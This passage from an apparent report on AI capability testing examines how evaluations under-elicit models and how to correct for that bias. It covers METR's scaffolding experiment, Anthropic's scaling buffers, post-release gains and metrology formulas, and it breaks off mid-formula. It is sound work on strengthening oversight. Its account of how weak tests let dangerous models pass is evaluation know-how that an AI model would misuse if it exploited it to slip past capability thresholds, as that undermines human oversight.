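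The testers then kept the June model and improved the agent built on it. They rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. In the final version, the agent proposed eight actions at every step and took the one that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest. This agent solved 38% of the tasks (give or take 6 points), a gain of 8 points that was not statistically significant. METR took the result as tentative evidence that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent, but METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

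A developer who wants to set a margin from this experiment has to decide which gain is closer to its own situation. A company that tests a model halfway through development, before the model has learned to use tools, may be missing something like the 26 points, while one that tests the finished product is closer to the 8. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 8-point gain would be uncertain by about 8.5 points either way, so the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 16. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison might narrow this range. A cautious margin would come from the top of the range.

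According to METR, the estimate may be too high because the testers chose tasks they expected to be at the right level for these agents, which exaggerates differences between them, and because they had spent only a day or two trying to get raw GPT-4 to perform well. METR says it may also be too low because the tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI had probably done less tuning and easy gains could remain. The testers also had only limited access for fine-tuning and left out several obvious techniques. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so choosing the wrong scaffold can easily lower a score.

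The experiment accompanied METR's (2024) example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities. Under the protocol, developers adjust the measured score for further elicitation and scaling before comparing it with a threshold. The protocol links to the experiment for rough estimates of the gap but does not convert them into a numerical adjustment. METR wrote that it had no mapping from scores to safeguards that it felt able to defend.

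METR offered one very conservative bound instead. The protocol sorts tasks into levels, each with tasks about four times as long as the last, and adds up the success rates at all levels to get $L$. The horizon in hours is $H = 4^L/60$. If $H$ is below one hour, METR considered it unlikely that using the model, or scaling it up by another factor of four, would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. In effect, this is a large fixed margin that was not derived from a measured gap. Probably few leading models would still fall below one hour. AISI's estimates for the best current models on cyber tasks start at about two hours, though AISI calculates horizons differently.

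### What a margin buys and what it costs

The table uses the earlier 100-task example to show how much protection each of these numbers would give if the developer added it to the upper limit of the interval. It covers the model at 53%, with its 15-point gap, and a second model whose true level is 30% and which the test measures correctly.

| Margin | Origin of the number | Most solved that still passes | Model at 53% wrongly passes | Model at 30% wrongly fails |
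|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No margin | 40 | 70% | 1% |
| 8 points | METR's extra effort | 32 | 13% | 29% |
| 10.5 points | Gain of 5, steeper slope | 30 | 6% | 46% |
| 15 points | The true gap | 26 | 0.9% | 78% |
| 19.5 points | Gain of 20, steeper slope | 22 | 0.07% | 95% |

Even an 8-point margin, about half the true gap, cuts false passes from 70% to 13%. Part of that protection comes from the test being small, because with 100 tasks the confidence interval lowers the cut-off by almost 10 more points. With 1,000 tasks the interval shrinks, the cut-off rises to 38.9%, and the model at 53% passes about 73% of the time despite the margin. If the developer runs enough tasks, a margin smaller than the gap fails in the same way as no margin.

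The last column shows how often each margin would hold back a harmless model that is 20 points under the line. A margin that matches the gap would do so in about four tests out of five. A developer can accept that if the consequence is another month of testing, which METR suggests as the usual first response to a crossed threshold, but it is harder to accept if the consequence is months of security work.

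### Buffers in company policies

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, included a numerical margin that Anthropic (2026) calls a "6x scaling buffer". The tests were supposed to give warning early enough that a model could grow sixfold in scale before it became dangerous. Developers usually measure this kind of growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. For example, tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency is a ninefold increase.

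The same policy also had a margin in the scoring. Davidson and colleagues report that Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. Anthropic presented these figures as conservative, to leave room for a buffer. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks 80% of the time, another 40 tasks 35% of the time and the remaining 30 never, its average score is 38%, but it passes 70 tasks under this rule, well above the 50 needed to meet the threshold. The rule allows for users who retry many times, but it doesn't correct for under-elicitation on the 30 tasks the model always fails, even if all it lacks is a tool.

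Anthropic had trouble with the sixfold buffer within a year. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, it found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, because its "current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and judged the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale. It also found that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several answers. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation.

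Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, does not include the buffer in its table of thresholds. For each threshold, the table recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is under control, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed one. A footnote still uses multiples of effective compute, but to define what it would mean for AI to double the pace of AI research. OpenAI's framework has no figure for the elicitation gap either.

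In its February 2026 notes on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the company's AI research threshold, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. The result was so close that adding a sixfold buffer would probably have reversed it.

### Points, compute or time

A margin in score points is the simplest because a developer can apply it without conversion. But it doesn't transfer well between benchmarks, since 10 points may represent very different amounts of skill on an easy benchmark and a hard one. The value of a point also varies within a benchmark, and METR agrees that a rise from 0% to 10% on a task should probably count for more than a rise from 70% to 80%. METR chose its horizon partly for this reason, hoping that a buffer of a given size would mean the same thing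 anywhere on the scale. A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels has a horizon of 1.7 hours. If better elicitation added METR's 8 points on each of the three hardest of these levels, the horizon would be 2.4 hours.

A compute multiple applies to any test with a known slope, and a developer can compare it directly with plans for the next training run. But one multiple often has to cover both larger models and better ways of using them, as Anthropic's sixfold buffer had to until the next round of tests. Anthropic's 2026 policy illustrates a baseline pace of progress with ninefold growth in effective compute over a year. At that pace, effective compute triples in six months, which leaves a factor of two from a sixfold buffer for techniques that the testers missed. Most of the enhancements in the 2023 survey were worth more than a factor of five.

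Time until the next test is the easiest form of margin to check, because anyone can see whether a company tested on schedule. A retest also picks up techniques invented since the last one. But scheduling a retest doesn't protect against a gap that already exists on the day of the test, and a short interval can make the testing worse, as Anthropic found with its three-month rule. Retesting also helps only if the developer can still act on the result. A company can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back published weights, so their margin has to last for as long as anyone uses them.

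### How well past gains predict the next one

All three forms depend on past gains being a fair guide to the gap the tester faces, and the survey contains much evidence against this. The same technique can produce very different gains on different tasks. Human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, by a margin that Davidson and colleagues convert to a gain of more than 3,900. On many standard language benchmarks, however, there was no gain. Step-by-step reasoning gave Google's PaLM models a gain of more than 9 on several benchmarks. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a newer family of models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks, and a meaningless figure on the eighth because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

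Very large gains can be an artefact of the unit. If more training compute hardly improves scores on a benchmark, even a modest improvement is equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. The unit also doesn't work for tasks a bare model cannot attempt at all, such as running code or controlling laboratory equipment. No amount of training compute would match the scaffold on these tasks, so the survey gives no figure for several agent systems. Unfortunately, many dangerous-capability tests evaluate agents. Researchers also tend to publish the comparisons that make their technique look good, which raises the average.

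The gains from separate enhancements may not combine fully. If they multiplied, a developer who had missed Toolformer's tools, step-by-step reasoning and the answer-picker would have missed a combined gain of $20 \times 9 \times 26 = 4{,}680$. At 15 points per tenfold increase, that is 55 points, enough to take the model in the example from 38% to 93%. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish long before that. Their figures for Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers, show that the benefit of combining enhancements can vary widely. When the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one, the gain on one set of maths problems rose from 5 to 6. On a harder set it rose from 1,700 to 1.2 million, a figure so large that they attribute it to the straight-line assumption. When researchers added six coding improvements to DeepMind's AlphaCode one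 after another, the score fell slightly at three of the steps but almost doubled overall.

Eli and Joel tried to extend the survey for SaferAI, a risk assessment group, by estimating how quickly the gains grow over time. They arrived at very rough rates and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. One of their main doubts is about using the gain on an average task to represent every kind of work. A capability threshold concerns a specific task, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, and a technique with an average gain of 5 could have a gain of 1 or 50 on that task. They recommend measuring the gains directly on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities.

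The figures also go out of date. The survey draws on GPT-3 and PaLM, and METR's experiment used GPT-4. Developers now build some of the same techniques into their models during training, which should shrink the part of the gap those techniques account for. A reader's comment on the post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that the gap has narrowed or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) now elicits much of a model's capability. The commenter expects this mainly on tasks like those covered in training and at similar budgets, and concedes that messier real-world work could still be under-elicited.

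However, Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from enhancements than smaller ones, and AISI's budget curves show newer models gaining more from extra tokens on cyber tasks. A factor from 2023 may therefore be too large for simple prompting and too small for long agentic work, and a developer cannot correct both errors with one number.

### Gains that arise after release

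Even if a test measures a model's capabilities perfectly at release, a gap can open later because users keep inventing techniques. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) sort these later gains by origin in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. Some come from using more compute when the model runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Others come from scaffolds and narrow fine-tuning. Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own complex scaffold around Claude Code. The rest come from assets the developer never had, such as classified data or military hardware.

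The three kinds of gain are not equally predictable, which matters when setting a margin. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider extra running compute the most promising to forecast because regular scaling laws are emerging. Researchers can measure the gains from particular scaffolds, but these are harder to extrapolate. With restricted assets, even the current gain is hard to establish. The group concludes that safety decisions cannot easily rely much on forecasts at present. A developer could still set a defensible margin for larger compute budgets while admitting that it has no basis for one against a foreign government's laboratory.

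Scaffolds also spread more easily than models, because training a frontier model is very expensive but anyone can copy a scaffold once its design is public. A gain that only an expert team could achieve in January may be a free download by June, which raises the capability that every class of user can get from the same model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes the difficulty for a developer who publishes a model's weights: its testers would have to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community.

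### Re-estimating the margin for each model

Defenders of margins can answer much of this by dropping the universal factor and estimating a new margin for each model. In METR's elicitation guidelines, testers read the transcripts of failed runs and sort the failures. Some are spurious, such as refusals or a bug that cuts off the instructions, and the testers fix these or count the run as a success. Failures of reasoning or knowledge with no obvious remedy count as real if serious attempts to fix them on practice tasks have not worked. Suppose that 9 of the 62 failures in the example turn out to be spurious. The score rises to 47%, the upper limit of the interval rises to about 57%, and the model no longer passes. This estimate comes from the model and test in question, so it doesn't need a slope or an average task. METR had not yet tried the full procedure when it published the guidelines,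 and called them informed guesses.

Another way to estimate the gap is to spend more effort on elicitation. If a capable team works on a model for another month and gains little, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will get much more out of it without a large effort. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and general progress may make further gains easy a year later. METR put the cost of a full evaluation at under $2 million, or about $20 million a year for ten, which a large company can afford.

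The commenter on AI overhang suggests a bound that takes less work to estimate. A tester could look at how well the model does on the kinds of task it practised during reinforcement learning, and assume that better elicitation would bring it to the same level on messier tasks. This method is valid only if the tester can tell which practised tasks are as hard as the dangerous one.

METR also wants developers to check their margins afterwards. Its guidelines ask evaluators to declare that they believe the margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score, or someone compares the projection with what the model turned out to do. Over several models, these checks would produce a track record of real gaps. Suppose a developer's last five models gained 4, 9, 6, 15 and 11 points in the year after testing. A margin equal to the average, 9 points, would have been too small for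 two of them. A margin of 15 would have covered all five, but if the next model's gap comes from the same distribution, there is a one-in-six chance that it will be larger than any of them. Reducing that chance to 5% would require records for 19 earlier models, and the oldest of those would be poor guides to the newest.

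## Correct the bias or carry it in the uncertainty: the rules of metrology

Scales, thermometers and length gauges can also have one-sided errors, and metrologists prefer to correct the measurement rather than add a margin. Their common rulebook is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), published by JCGM (2008), a joint committee of international standards bodies. The same text is an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008), which was last reviewed and confirmed in August 2025.

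### Correcting the score

When a tester recognises an effect that pushes results one way by enough to matter, JCGM's rule is to estimate the size of the push and correct the result for it. Its example is a voltmeter, which changes the voltage it measures because it draws a little current. An engineer can calculate the correction from the impedances of the meter and the resistor, but nobody knows those values exactly, so the doubt about them becomes one component of the uncertainty of the final result.

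Let $y$ be the measured value, $\delta$ the bias (negative when the test reads low), $u_s$ the standard uncertainty from random error and $u_\delta$ the standard uncertainty of the bias estimate. Then

$$y_{\text{cor}} = y - \delta, \qquad u_c = \sqrt{u_s^2 + u_\delta^2}.$$

Metrologists add the uncertainty components in quadrature, meaning they square them, add the squares and take the square root to get the combined standard uncertainty $u_c$. The expanded uncertainty is $U = k\,u_c$, where the coverage factor $k$ is usually between 2 and 3. With $k = 2$ and roughly normal errors, the interval $y_{\text{cor}} \pm U$ has a confidence level of about 95%.

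If the developer of the model that solved 38 of 100 tasks has estimated the elicitation gap, from past models or from a month of extra work, at 15 points with a standard uncertainty of 6, then the bias is −15. The best estimate of the score becomes 38 + 15 = 53%, which is above the 50% threshold. The combined standard uncertainty is $\sqrt{4.85^2 + 6^2} \approx 7.7$ points, and the interval runs from about 38% to 68%.

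The correction, unlike a cautious margin, is the developer's best estimate of the gap, as likely to be too large as too small. JCGM warns against confusing the evaluation of uncertainty with setting a safety limit. A developer who wants extra caution should add it to the decision rule, where outsiders can see it.

JCGM assumes that testers have made every effort to find systematic effects, but accepts that an effect nobody has recognised adds to the error without appearing in the uncertainty. Under-elicitation is partly recognised. A developer who knows that its scaffold lacks a debugger can estimate what a debugger would add, but cannot do the same for a technique nobody has thought of yet. The value of a correction can also drift, which an article in the OIML Bulletin (2026), the journal of the International Organization of Legal Metrology, counts among the uncertainties that remain after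 correcting. For an AI model, the drift would come from users finding better ways to run it.

### Leaving a known bias in place

Laboratories and factories often leave a known bias uncorrected because correcting it can require new software, and doing so by hand takes time and introduces mistakes. *Treatment of uncorrected bias*, part of a handbook from NIST, the American standards institute, adds a reason more relevant to AI testing. A laboratory may have documented a bias without fully understanding its cause, or without being able to reproduce it, which makes a correction hard to defend. In such cases, NIST advises reporting the measurement as taken and adjusting the uncertainty. A developer who suspects that its scaffold lowers the model's score, but cannot say exactly why, is in much the same position.

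JCGM discourages carrying an uncorrected bias in the uncertainty except in special circumstances, but people do it anyway, in different ways. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, compared three formulas. In all three, $u_c$ is the standard uncertainty the result would have had after correction.

Some industrial practitioners, trying to follow the GUM, had treated the bias as one more uncertainty component. They added it in quadrature before applying the coverage factor:

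$$U_{\text{early}} = k\sqrt{u_c^2 + \delta^2}.$$

A second group of users applied the coverage factor to the ordinary uncertainty alone, and added the bias in quadrature afterwards:

$$U_{\text{late}} = \sqrt{k^2u_c^2 + \delta^2}.$$

Phillips and colleagues proposed keeping the sign of the bias and adding it directly, which gives a different uncertainty above the result and below it:

$$U_+ = k\,u_c - \delta, \qquad U_- = k\,u_c + \delta.$$

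If either of these is negative, it is set to zero. Otherwise the signed sum gives the same limits as a correction would, but the limits are stated around the uncorrected result.

Phillips and colleagues calculated how often each interval contains the true value when errors are normally distributed. With $k = 2$, the nominal coverage is about 95%. When the bias is twice the standard uncertainty, early quadrature covers the true value nearly 100% of the time and late quadrature less than 80%. The signed sum covers it 95% of the time until the bias exceeds $k\,u_c$, and slightly more often beyond that.

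With $\delta = -2u_c$, late quadrature gives $U = \sqrt{4 + 4}\,u_c \approx 2.83\,u_c$. The true value probably lies around $2u_c$ above the measured one, so the upper limit is only $0.83\,u_c$ beyond the most likely position. If the error is normal, the true value exceeds that limit about 20% of the time. All of the misses are in this direction, which is the dangerous one for a capability test. The formula gets worse as the bias grows relative to $u_c$. When the bias is four times the standard uncertainty, coverage is about 68%, and it falls towards 50% as the bias grows further.

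Early quadrature has the opposite fault of making the interval too wide. Factories accept a part only if its measured size is inside the permitted range by at least the expanded uncertainty, so a wider interval leaves less room for acceptable parts. In a typical case with a bias of four standard uncertainties, the signed sum uses up 37.5% of the permitted range, late quadrature 56%, and early quadrature more than 100%, so a factory using early quadrature could accept nothing.

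One of the worked cases in Phillips and colleagues has the same sign as under-elicitation. A machine inspects parts 100 mm long. To check it, an operator measures a reference standard, an object of independently known length, 15 times. The readings average 4.0 µm too short and have a standard deviation of 3.0 µm. The standard's own length is uncertain by 1.5 µm, and all the other sources together contribute 5.0 µm. So

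$$u_c = \sqrt{5.0^2 + \frac{3.0^2}{15} + 1.5^2} \approx 5.3\ \text{µm},$$

$$U_+ = 2u_c + 4.0 \approx 14.6\ \text{µm}, \qquad U_- = 2u_c - 4.0 \approx 6.6\ \text{µm}.$$

The factory reports each length as measured, with an allowance of 14.6 µm upwards and 6.6 µm downwards.

Medical laboratories still disagree about how to handle uncorrected bias, partly because regulators may forbid them to correct a patient's result. Westgard (2021), in *Uncertainty in How to Calculate Measurement Uncertainty*, notes that the 2019 international guidance for these laboratories has no option for a significant bias that stays uncorrected, and that a Spanish group has filled this gap with the early-quadrature formula. He also quotes a 2019 review by Frenkel and colleagues, which found that every proposal for uncorrected bias adds to the uncertainty components either the bias or its square, and squaring discards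 the sign.

Westgard illustrates the effect with a true value of 100, a random component of 10 and a test that reads 20 too low. Around the reported 80, combining the bias in quadrature before expanding the interval gives 36 to 124, and combining it afterwards gives 52 to 108. Adding the bias with its sign gives 80.4 to 119.6, the same range a correction would have produced. He recommends this signed sum, arguing that a taboo against altering the reported result need not extend to the interval. A developer could do the same by publishing 38%, the score its runs produced, with an interval that lies mostly above it.

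### The three formulas on 38 out of 100

For the example model, $u_c = 7.72$, $\delta = -15$ and $k = 2$. The three upper limits are then

$$\text{early: } 38 + 2\sqrt{7.72^2 + 15^2} = 38 + 33.7 \approx 72\%,$$

$$\text{late: } 38 + \sqrt{15.4^2 + 15^2} = 38 + 21.5 \approx 60\%,$$

$$\text{signed: } 38 + (15.4 + 15) = 38 + 30.4 \approx 68\%.$$

All three are above 50%, so the model does not pass under any of the formulas. The formulas disagree about models with lower scores. The table shows the highest score that each formula would still pass, and how often it would then misjudge each of two models. It assumes, as the developer believes, that the gap varies from test to test around 15 points with a standard deviation of 6. The first model has an accessible capability of 53% and should fail. The second is at 30% and should pass, but the test under-elicits it by the same average gap, so it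 solves 15 tasks on average.

| Treatment of the gap | Upper limit for a score of 38 | Most solved that still passes | Model at 53% wrongly passes | Model at 30% wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 47.5% | 40 | 63% | below 0.1% |
| Early quadrature | 72% | 16 | 0.3% | 42% |
| Late quadrature | 60% | 28 | 11% | 3% |
| Signed sum | 68% | 20 | 1.2% | 22% |

Late quadrature's protection depends on the test being small, though a developer might prefer it because it looks like a reasonable compromise. With 1,000 tasks and a gap known to within 2 points, $u_c$ falls to 2.5 and the upper limit for a score of 38% is 53.8%. The accessible capability would fall within that limit only about 63% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the signed sum. A developer who wants fewer wrongly failed models can instead choose a smaller $k$, and everyone can see that choice.

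Westgard also lists a fourth formula, which extends the interval by $U + |\delta|$ on both sides and would give the example model a range from 8% to 68%. When the test reads low, the upper limit is the same as with the signed sum, so a threshold decision would not change.

### Several biases at once

A capability test usually falls short in more than one way. Phillips and colleagues add separate biases with their signs and combine the uncertainties in quadrature. In their example, the machine that reads 4.0 µm short is also in a warm factory, where expansion makes parts read about 6.5 µm long. The net bias is +2.5 µm. The combined uncertainty is 9.6 µm, larger than either of its parts (5.3 and 8.0 µm), because uncertainties accumulate even when the biases partly cancel.

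They then fit the machine with an accessory that reads 2.0 µm short, and judge that the first bias already includes 30% to 50% of this error. To avoid counting that part twice, they subtract 40%, the middle of the range, and count only 1.2 µm, which makes the net bias +1.3 µm. The overlap could be off by up to 10% of 2.0 µm either way, so they add a separate uncertainty component for it, $0.2/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.12$ µm.

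The same method works for an elicitation gap. Suppose a developer tries a larger token budget on practice tasks and gains 9 points, then returns to the old budget, tries a better scaffold and gains 10. Both changes may have helped on some of the same tasks, so the sum of the gains may count some improvement twice. Without better evidence, the developer judges that between 0 and 80% of the scaffold's gain overlaps with the budget's, and subtracts the midpoint, 4 points, from the total. Some test questions may also have leaked into the training data, which would raise the score and partly offset the under-elicitation.

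| Source | Effect on the score (points) | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of 100 tasks | 0 | 4.85 |
| Token limit too low | −9 | 4 |
| Weak scaffold | −10 | 4 |
| Overlap between the two | +4 | 2.3 |
| Leaked questions | +3 | 1.5 |
| Net | −12 | 7.9 |

The signed sum now gives an upper limit of $38 + 12 + 15.9 \approx 66\%$. Without the leak, the gap would have been 15 points with an uncertainty of 6, and the upper limit would have been about 68%.

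Two improvements can also produce a larger gain together than the sum of their separate gains. In *Interaction Scaling*, extra tokens helped only when the model revised its work after feedback, so a tester who measured a revision loop and a larger budget one at a time and added the gains could underestimate their combined effect. The arithmetic can account for this, but testers have to run both improvements together to learn whether the sum is too high or too low.

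JCGM expects a laboratory to publish a list of this kind, with every component, how the laboratory evaluated it, and enough detail for someone to update the result when new information arrives. OpenAI says it accounts for the uncertainty of elicitation but gives no figure, which would fall well short of that. With the table, an outsider who found that a better scaffold adds only 6 points could replace the 10 and recalculate.

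### When a correction is worth making

Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, published a leaflet in 2017 on whether to correct a result for bias. *Treatment of an observed bias* recommends first trying to remove a bias that matters by changing the method. In AI testing, this means adding the missing tool or raising the budget and running the test again, which is better than any calculated correction if the developer has the resources.

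If that is impossible or impractical, and regulations allow a correction, Eurachem sets conditions for making one. The laboratory should understand the cause of the bias and be able to determine its size reliably, and the correction has to suit every sample that the method covers. The uncertainty of the correction must also be smaller than the uncertainty from leaving the bias in. A correction based on an unreliable estimate can make the result worse.

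A 15-point gap known to within 6 points meets the last of these conditions, but the others are harder to meet. The gap probably varies between tasks, since a low token limit does no harm on short tasks and can rule out success on long ones. It is also unclear whether the correction should be added or multiplied. Adding 15 points raises a score of 38% to 53%, and so does multiplying it by 1.39. But a score of 10% rises to 25% with the addition and to 14% with the multiplication. EMUE's *Additive or multiplicative corrections*, a worked example from a European metrology project, applies both types to the same pressure calibration data and shows that how a laboratory handles a known bias can change the probability that an instrument conforms to its specification.

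Appendix F of the GUM deals with a correction that varies. Its example is a temperature sensor whose error changes with temperature, when the laboratory wants to quote one uncertainty for the whole range. Some laboratories add the largest correction to the largest uncertainty. JCGM prefers to apply the average correction $\bar b$ everywhere and to include its variation in the uncertainty:

$$u_c^2 = \overline{u^2(y)} + \overline{u^2(b)} + u^2(\bar b).$$

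The bars mark averages over the range. The terms are the uncertainty of the uncorrected readings, the uncertainty in determining each correction, and the variance of the corrections around their average. If an elicitation gap grew evenly from 5 points on the shortest tasks to 25 on the longest, the average correction would be 15 and the last term would contribute $20/\sqrt{12} \approx 5.8$ points. Scores on the longest tasks would still be 10 points too low after the correction, and thresholds for autonomous cyberattacks mostly concern long tasks. JCGM asks anyone who uses an average correction to say so clearly.

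When a laboratory cannot justify correcting for a bias, Eurachem lists three options that chemists use: take no action, report the bias separately, or include it in the uncertainty. Taking no action can push a chemistry result in either direction, but with under-elicitation it almost always makes a model more likely to pass. A developer who finds the elicitation gap too uncertain to correct therefore has more reason to include it in the uncertainty.

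The leaflet also describes chemical methods that have zero bias by definition. These methods define the quantity they measure, as when a regulation limits the amount of a substance that a particular extraction procedure yields. Only the laboratory's errors in following the method remain. A developer could similarly define its threshold as 50% on a given benchmark with a given scaffold and 5 million tokens. The score would then need no correction for elicitation, but the threshold would no longer reflect what users could get from the model, and an attacker could exceed it with a better scaffold.

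### Judging the gap without a reference standard

The factory operator found the 4.0 µm bias by measuring an object of known length. The equivalent for an AI test would be a model whose accessible capability on the same tasks is already known. Testers usually have no such model, so they have to estimate the gap another way.

In metrology, a Type A evaluation of uncertainty uses statistics from repeated observations, and a Type B evaluation uses anything else, such as earlier data, general experience, a manufacturer's specifications or a handbook. The labels describe how the uncertainty was estimated, so either type can apply to random or systematic effects. *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (Taylor and Kuyatt, 1994) gives rules for turning a judgement into a standard uncertainty. The table applies these rules to a team that judges the gap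 to be between 5 and 25 points, a range with a midpoint of 15 and a half-width $a$ of 10.

| What the team is prepared to say about 5 to 25 | Rule | Uncertainty of the gap | Upper limit for a score of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance that the gap is inside | $1.48a$ | 14.8 | 84% |
| Two chances in three | $a$ | 10 | 75% |
| Certainly inside, all values equally likely | $a/\sqrt{3}$ | 5.8 | 68% |
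| Certainly inside, middle values likelier | $a/\sqrt{6}$ | 4.1 | 66% |

The estimate "between 5 and 25 points" is not usable until the team also states how sure it is, because the upper limit varies by 18 points depending on the team's confidence. A team that has never checked such a judgement against an outcome probably should not say it is certain.

JCGM also gives a way to account for doubt about an uncertainty that was set by judgement. If a team thinks its figure for the uncertainty could be off by a proportion $r$, the figure has about $1/(2r^2)$ degrees of freedom, a measure of how much information it is based on. A figure that could be off by 25% has 8 degrees of freedom, and one that could be off by 50% has 2. Fewer degrees of freedom mean a larger coverage factor. If the 6 points in the example could be off by 50%, the combined result has about 5 degrees of freedom, the coverage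 factor rises from 2 to 2.65, and the upper limit rises from 68% to 73%.

A Type B figure based on well-informed judgement can be as reliable as a Type A figure calculated from a small sample. By JCGM's formula, a standard deviation estimated from ten observations is itself uncertain by 24%. The developer whose last five models gained 9 points on average after testing could use that record for a Type A evaluation, with a standard deviation of 4.3. But that standard deviation would be uncertain by about 35%, and somebody would still have to judge whether the next model resembles the last five.

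JCGM describes the uncertainty of the method itself as perhaps the hardest component to evaluate, and this is true of elicitation too. Other methods, some still unknown, might give systematically different results that look equally valid, and there is no way to sample them. JCGM suggests having different laboratories measure the same quantity, or using different methods. For AI models, two evaluators could test the same version with scaffolds they built separately. If the model scored 38% with one scaffold and 47% with the other, the first evaluator would have an elicitation gap of at least roughly 9 points, apart from random error. Matching scores would be weaker evidence about the gap, because both teams may be missing the same techniques.

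The weak point is that the developer makes the judgement. An instrument maker who understates an uncertainty can expect customers to find out by checking the instrument against a standard. But a developer who puts the gap at 2 points with an uncertainty of 1 gets an upper limit of 49.9% and passes, and without a reference model, no one can tell from the test results that the estimate was too low.

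### A gap that cannot be negative

A normal distribution with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 14.8, as in the top row of the table, implies a 16% chance that the gap is below zero. But the gap cannot be negative if users can always fall back on the tester's own set-up. Appendix F of the GUM covers errors of this kind, where every possible value lies on one side of a limit.

One of its examples is a device that measures the height of a column of liquid. If the device leans by an angle $\beta$, it reads $h/\cos\beta$ for a true height $h$, which is never less than $h$. The most likely single value of the error is zero, but the average error is positive because all the other possibilities are on the same side. In another example, a chemist adds reagent to a solution until a signal appears. The amount added is always more than necessary. JCGM's advice is to assume a distribution for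 the excess, correct by its mean, and include its variance in the uncertainty. If the excess $z$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and $C_0$, the mean is $C_0/2$ and the variance is $C_0^2/12$. If small excesses are more likely, half of a normal curve may be a better model:

$$p(z) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\;e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}, \quad z \ge 0, \qquad \text{mean} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}, \quad \text{variance} = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\right).$$

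Suppose a team is confident that it has elicited the model well. It thinks the most likely gap is zero and the chance of a gap above 12 points is less than 5%. That matches $\sigma = 6$, which gives a mean of 4.8 points and a standard uncertainty of 3.6. The corrected score is 42.8%, the combined uncertainty is about 6.1, and the upper limit is about 55%. Even this optimistic judgement turns the pass into a fail, which the team would have missed if it had reported its most likely correction, zero.

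JCGM regards a symmetric interval as convenient unless errors in one direction have worse consequences than errors in the other. In that case a laboratory can set each limit separately, but it needs the whole distribution, not just its mean and standard deviation. A false pass and an unnecessary month of safeguards are not equally harmful, so the shape of the distribution's upper tail matters more in a threshold test than in most factory measurements.

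Very little is known about that shape. For the leaning device, geometry gives the error for any angle, and whoever installed it can judge how far it might lean. No comparable law gives the number of points lost when a tool is missing. The choice of scale also affects the answer. Suppose a team believes that better elicitation is worth anywhere from nothing to a 20-fold increase in training compute, and that a tenfold increase adds 15 points. The mean gap is 9.8 points if the team treats every number of points from 0 to 19.5 as equally likely, but 14 points if it treats every multiple of compute from 1 to 20 as equally likely. The team has the same limits and no other information in both cases.

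A team with no estimate of the gap can be sure only that it is at most 62 points, because the model solved 38% of the tasks. If all values up to 62 are equally likely, the corrected score is 69% and the upper limit of its interval is 106%. JCGM warns that limits can fall outside the possible range when one component of this type dominates the uncertainty. This interval contains every score above 38%, so the developer cannot pass the model without some evidence that large gaps are unlikely.

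## Report how large a gap would overturn the verdict

An evaluator who cannot quantify the elicitation gap can still calculate the tipping point, which is how large the gap would have to be to overturn the verdict. A verdict that holds unless the gap exceeds 30 points is much easier to accept than one that a 2-point gap would overturn.

One reason to report this gap comes from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which notes that a model can always be made to do better at a task, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. Statisticians have a similar difficulty with patients who drop out of a study, because nobody knows how they fared. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* suggests that researchers who struggle to specify the size of such a bias can calculate how large it would have to be to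 explain away their result.

### Patients who leave a trial

CodeBreaK200, a lung cancer trial, compared the new drug sotorasib with an older one, docetaxel. About 13% of the docetaxel group never received their drug, compared with 1.2% of the sotorasib group, and most of them withdrew within five weeks. The standard analysis assumes that patients who leave would have fared like similar patients who stayed. If the docetaxel patients who left were healthier than those who stayed, the analysis makes sotorasib look better than it is.

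Oodally, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints*, use this trial to explain how to test the assumption. A statistician takes the rate at which the disease would progress in patients who left, $\hat h(t)$, and multiplies it by a factor $\delta$:

$$h'(t) = \delta\,\hat h(t), \qquad S'(t) = \hat S(t)^{\delta},$$

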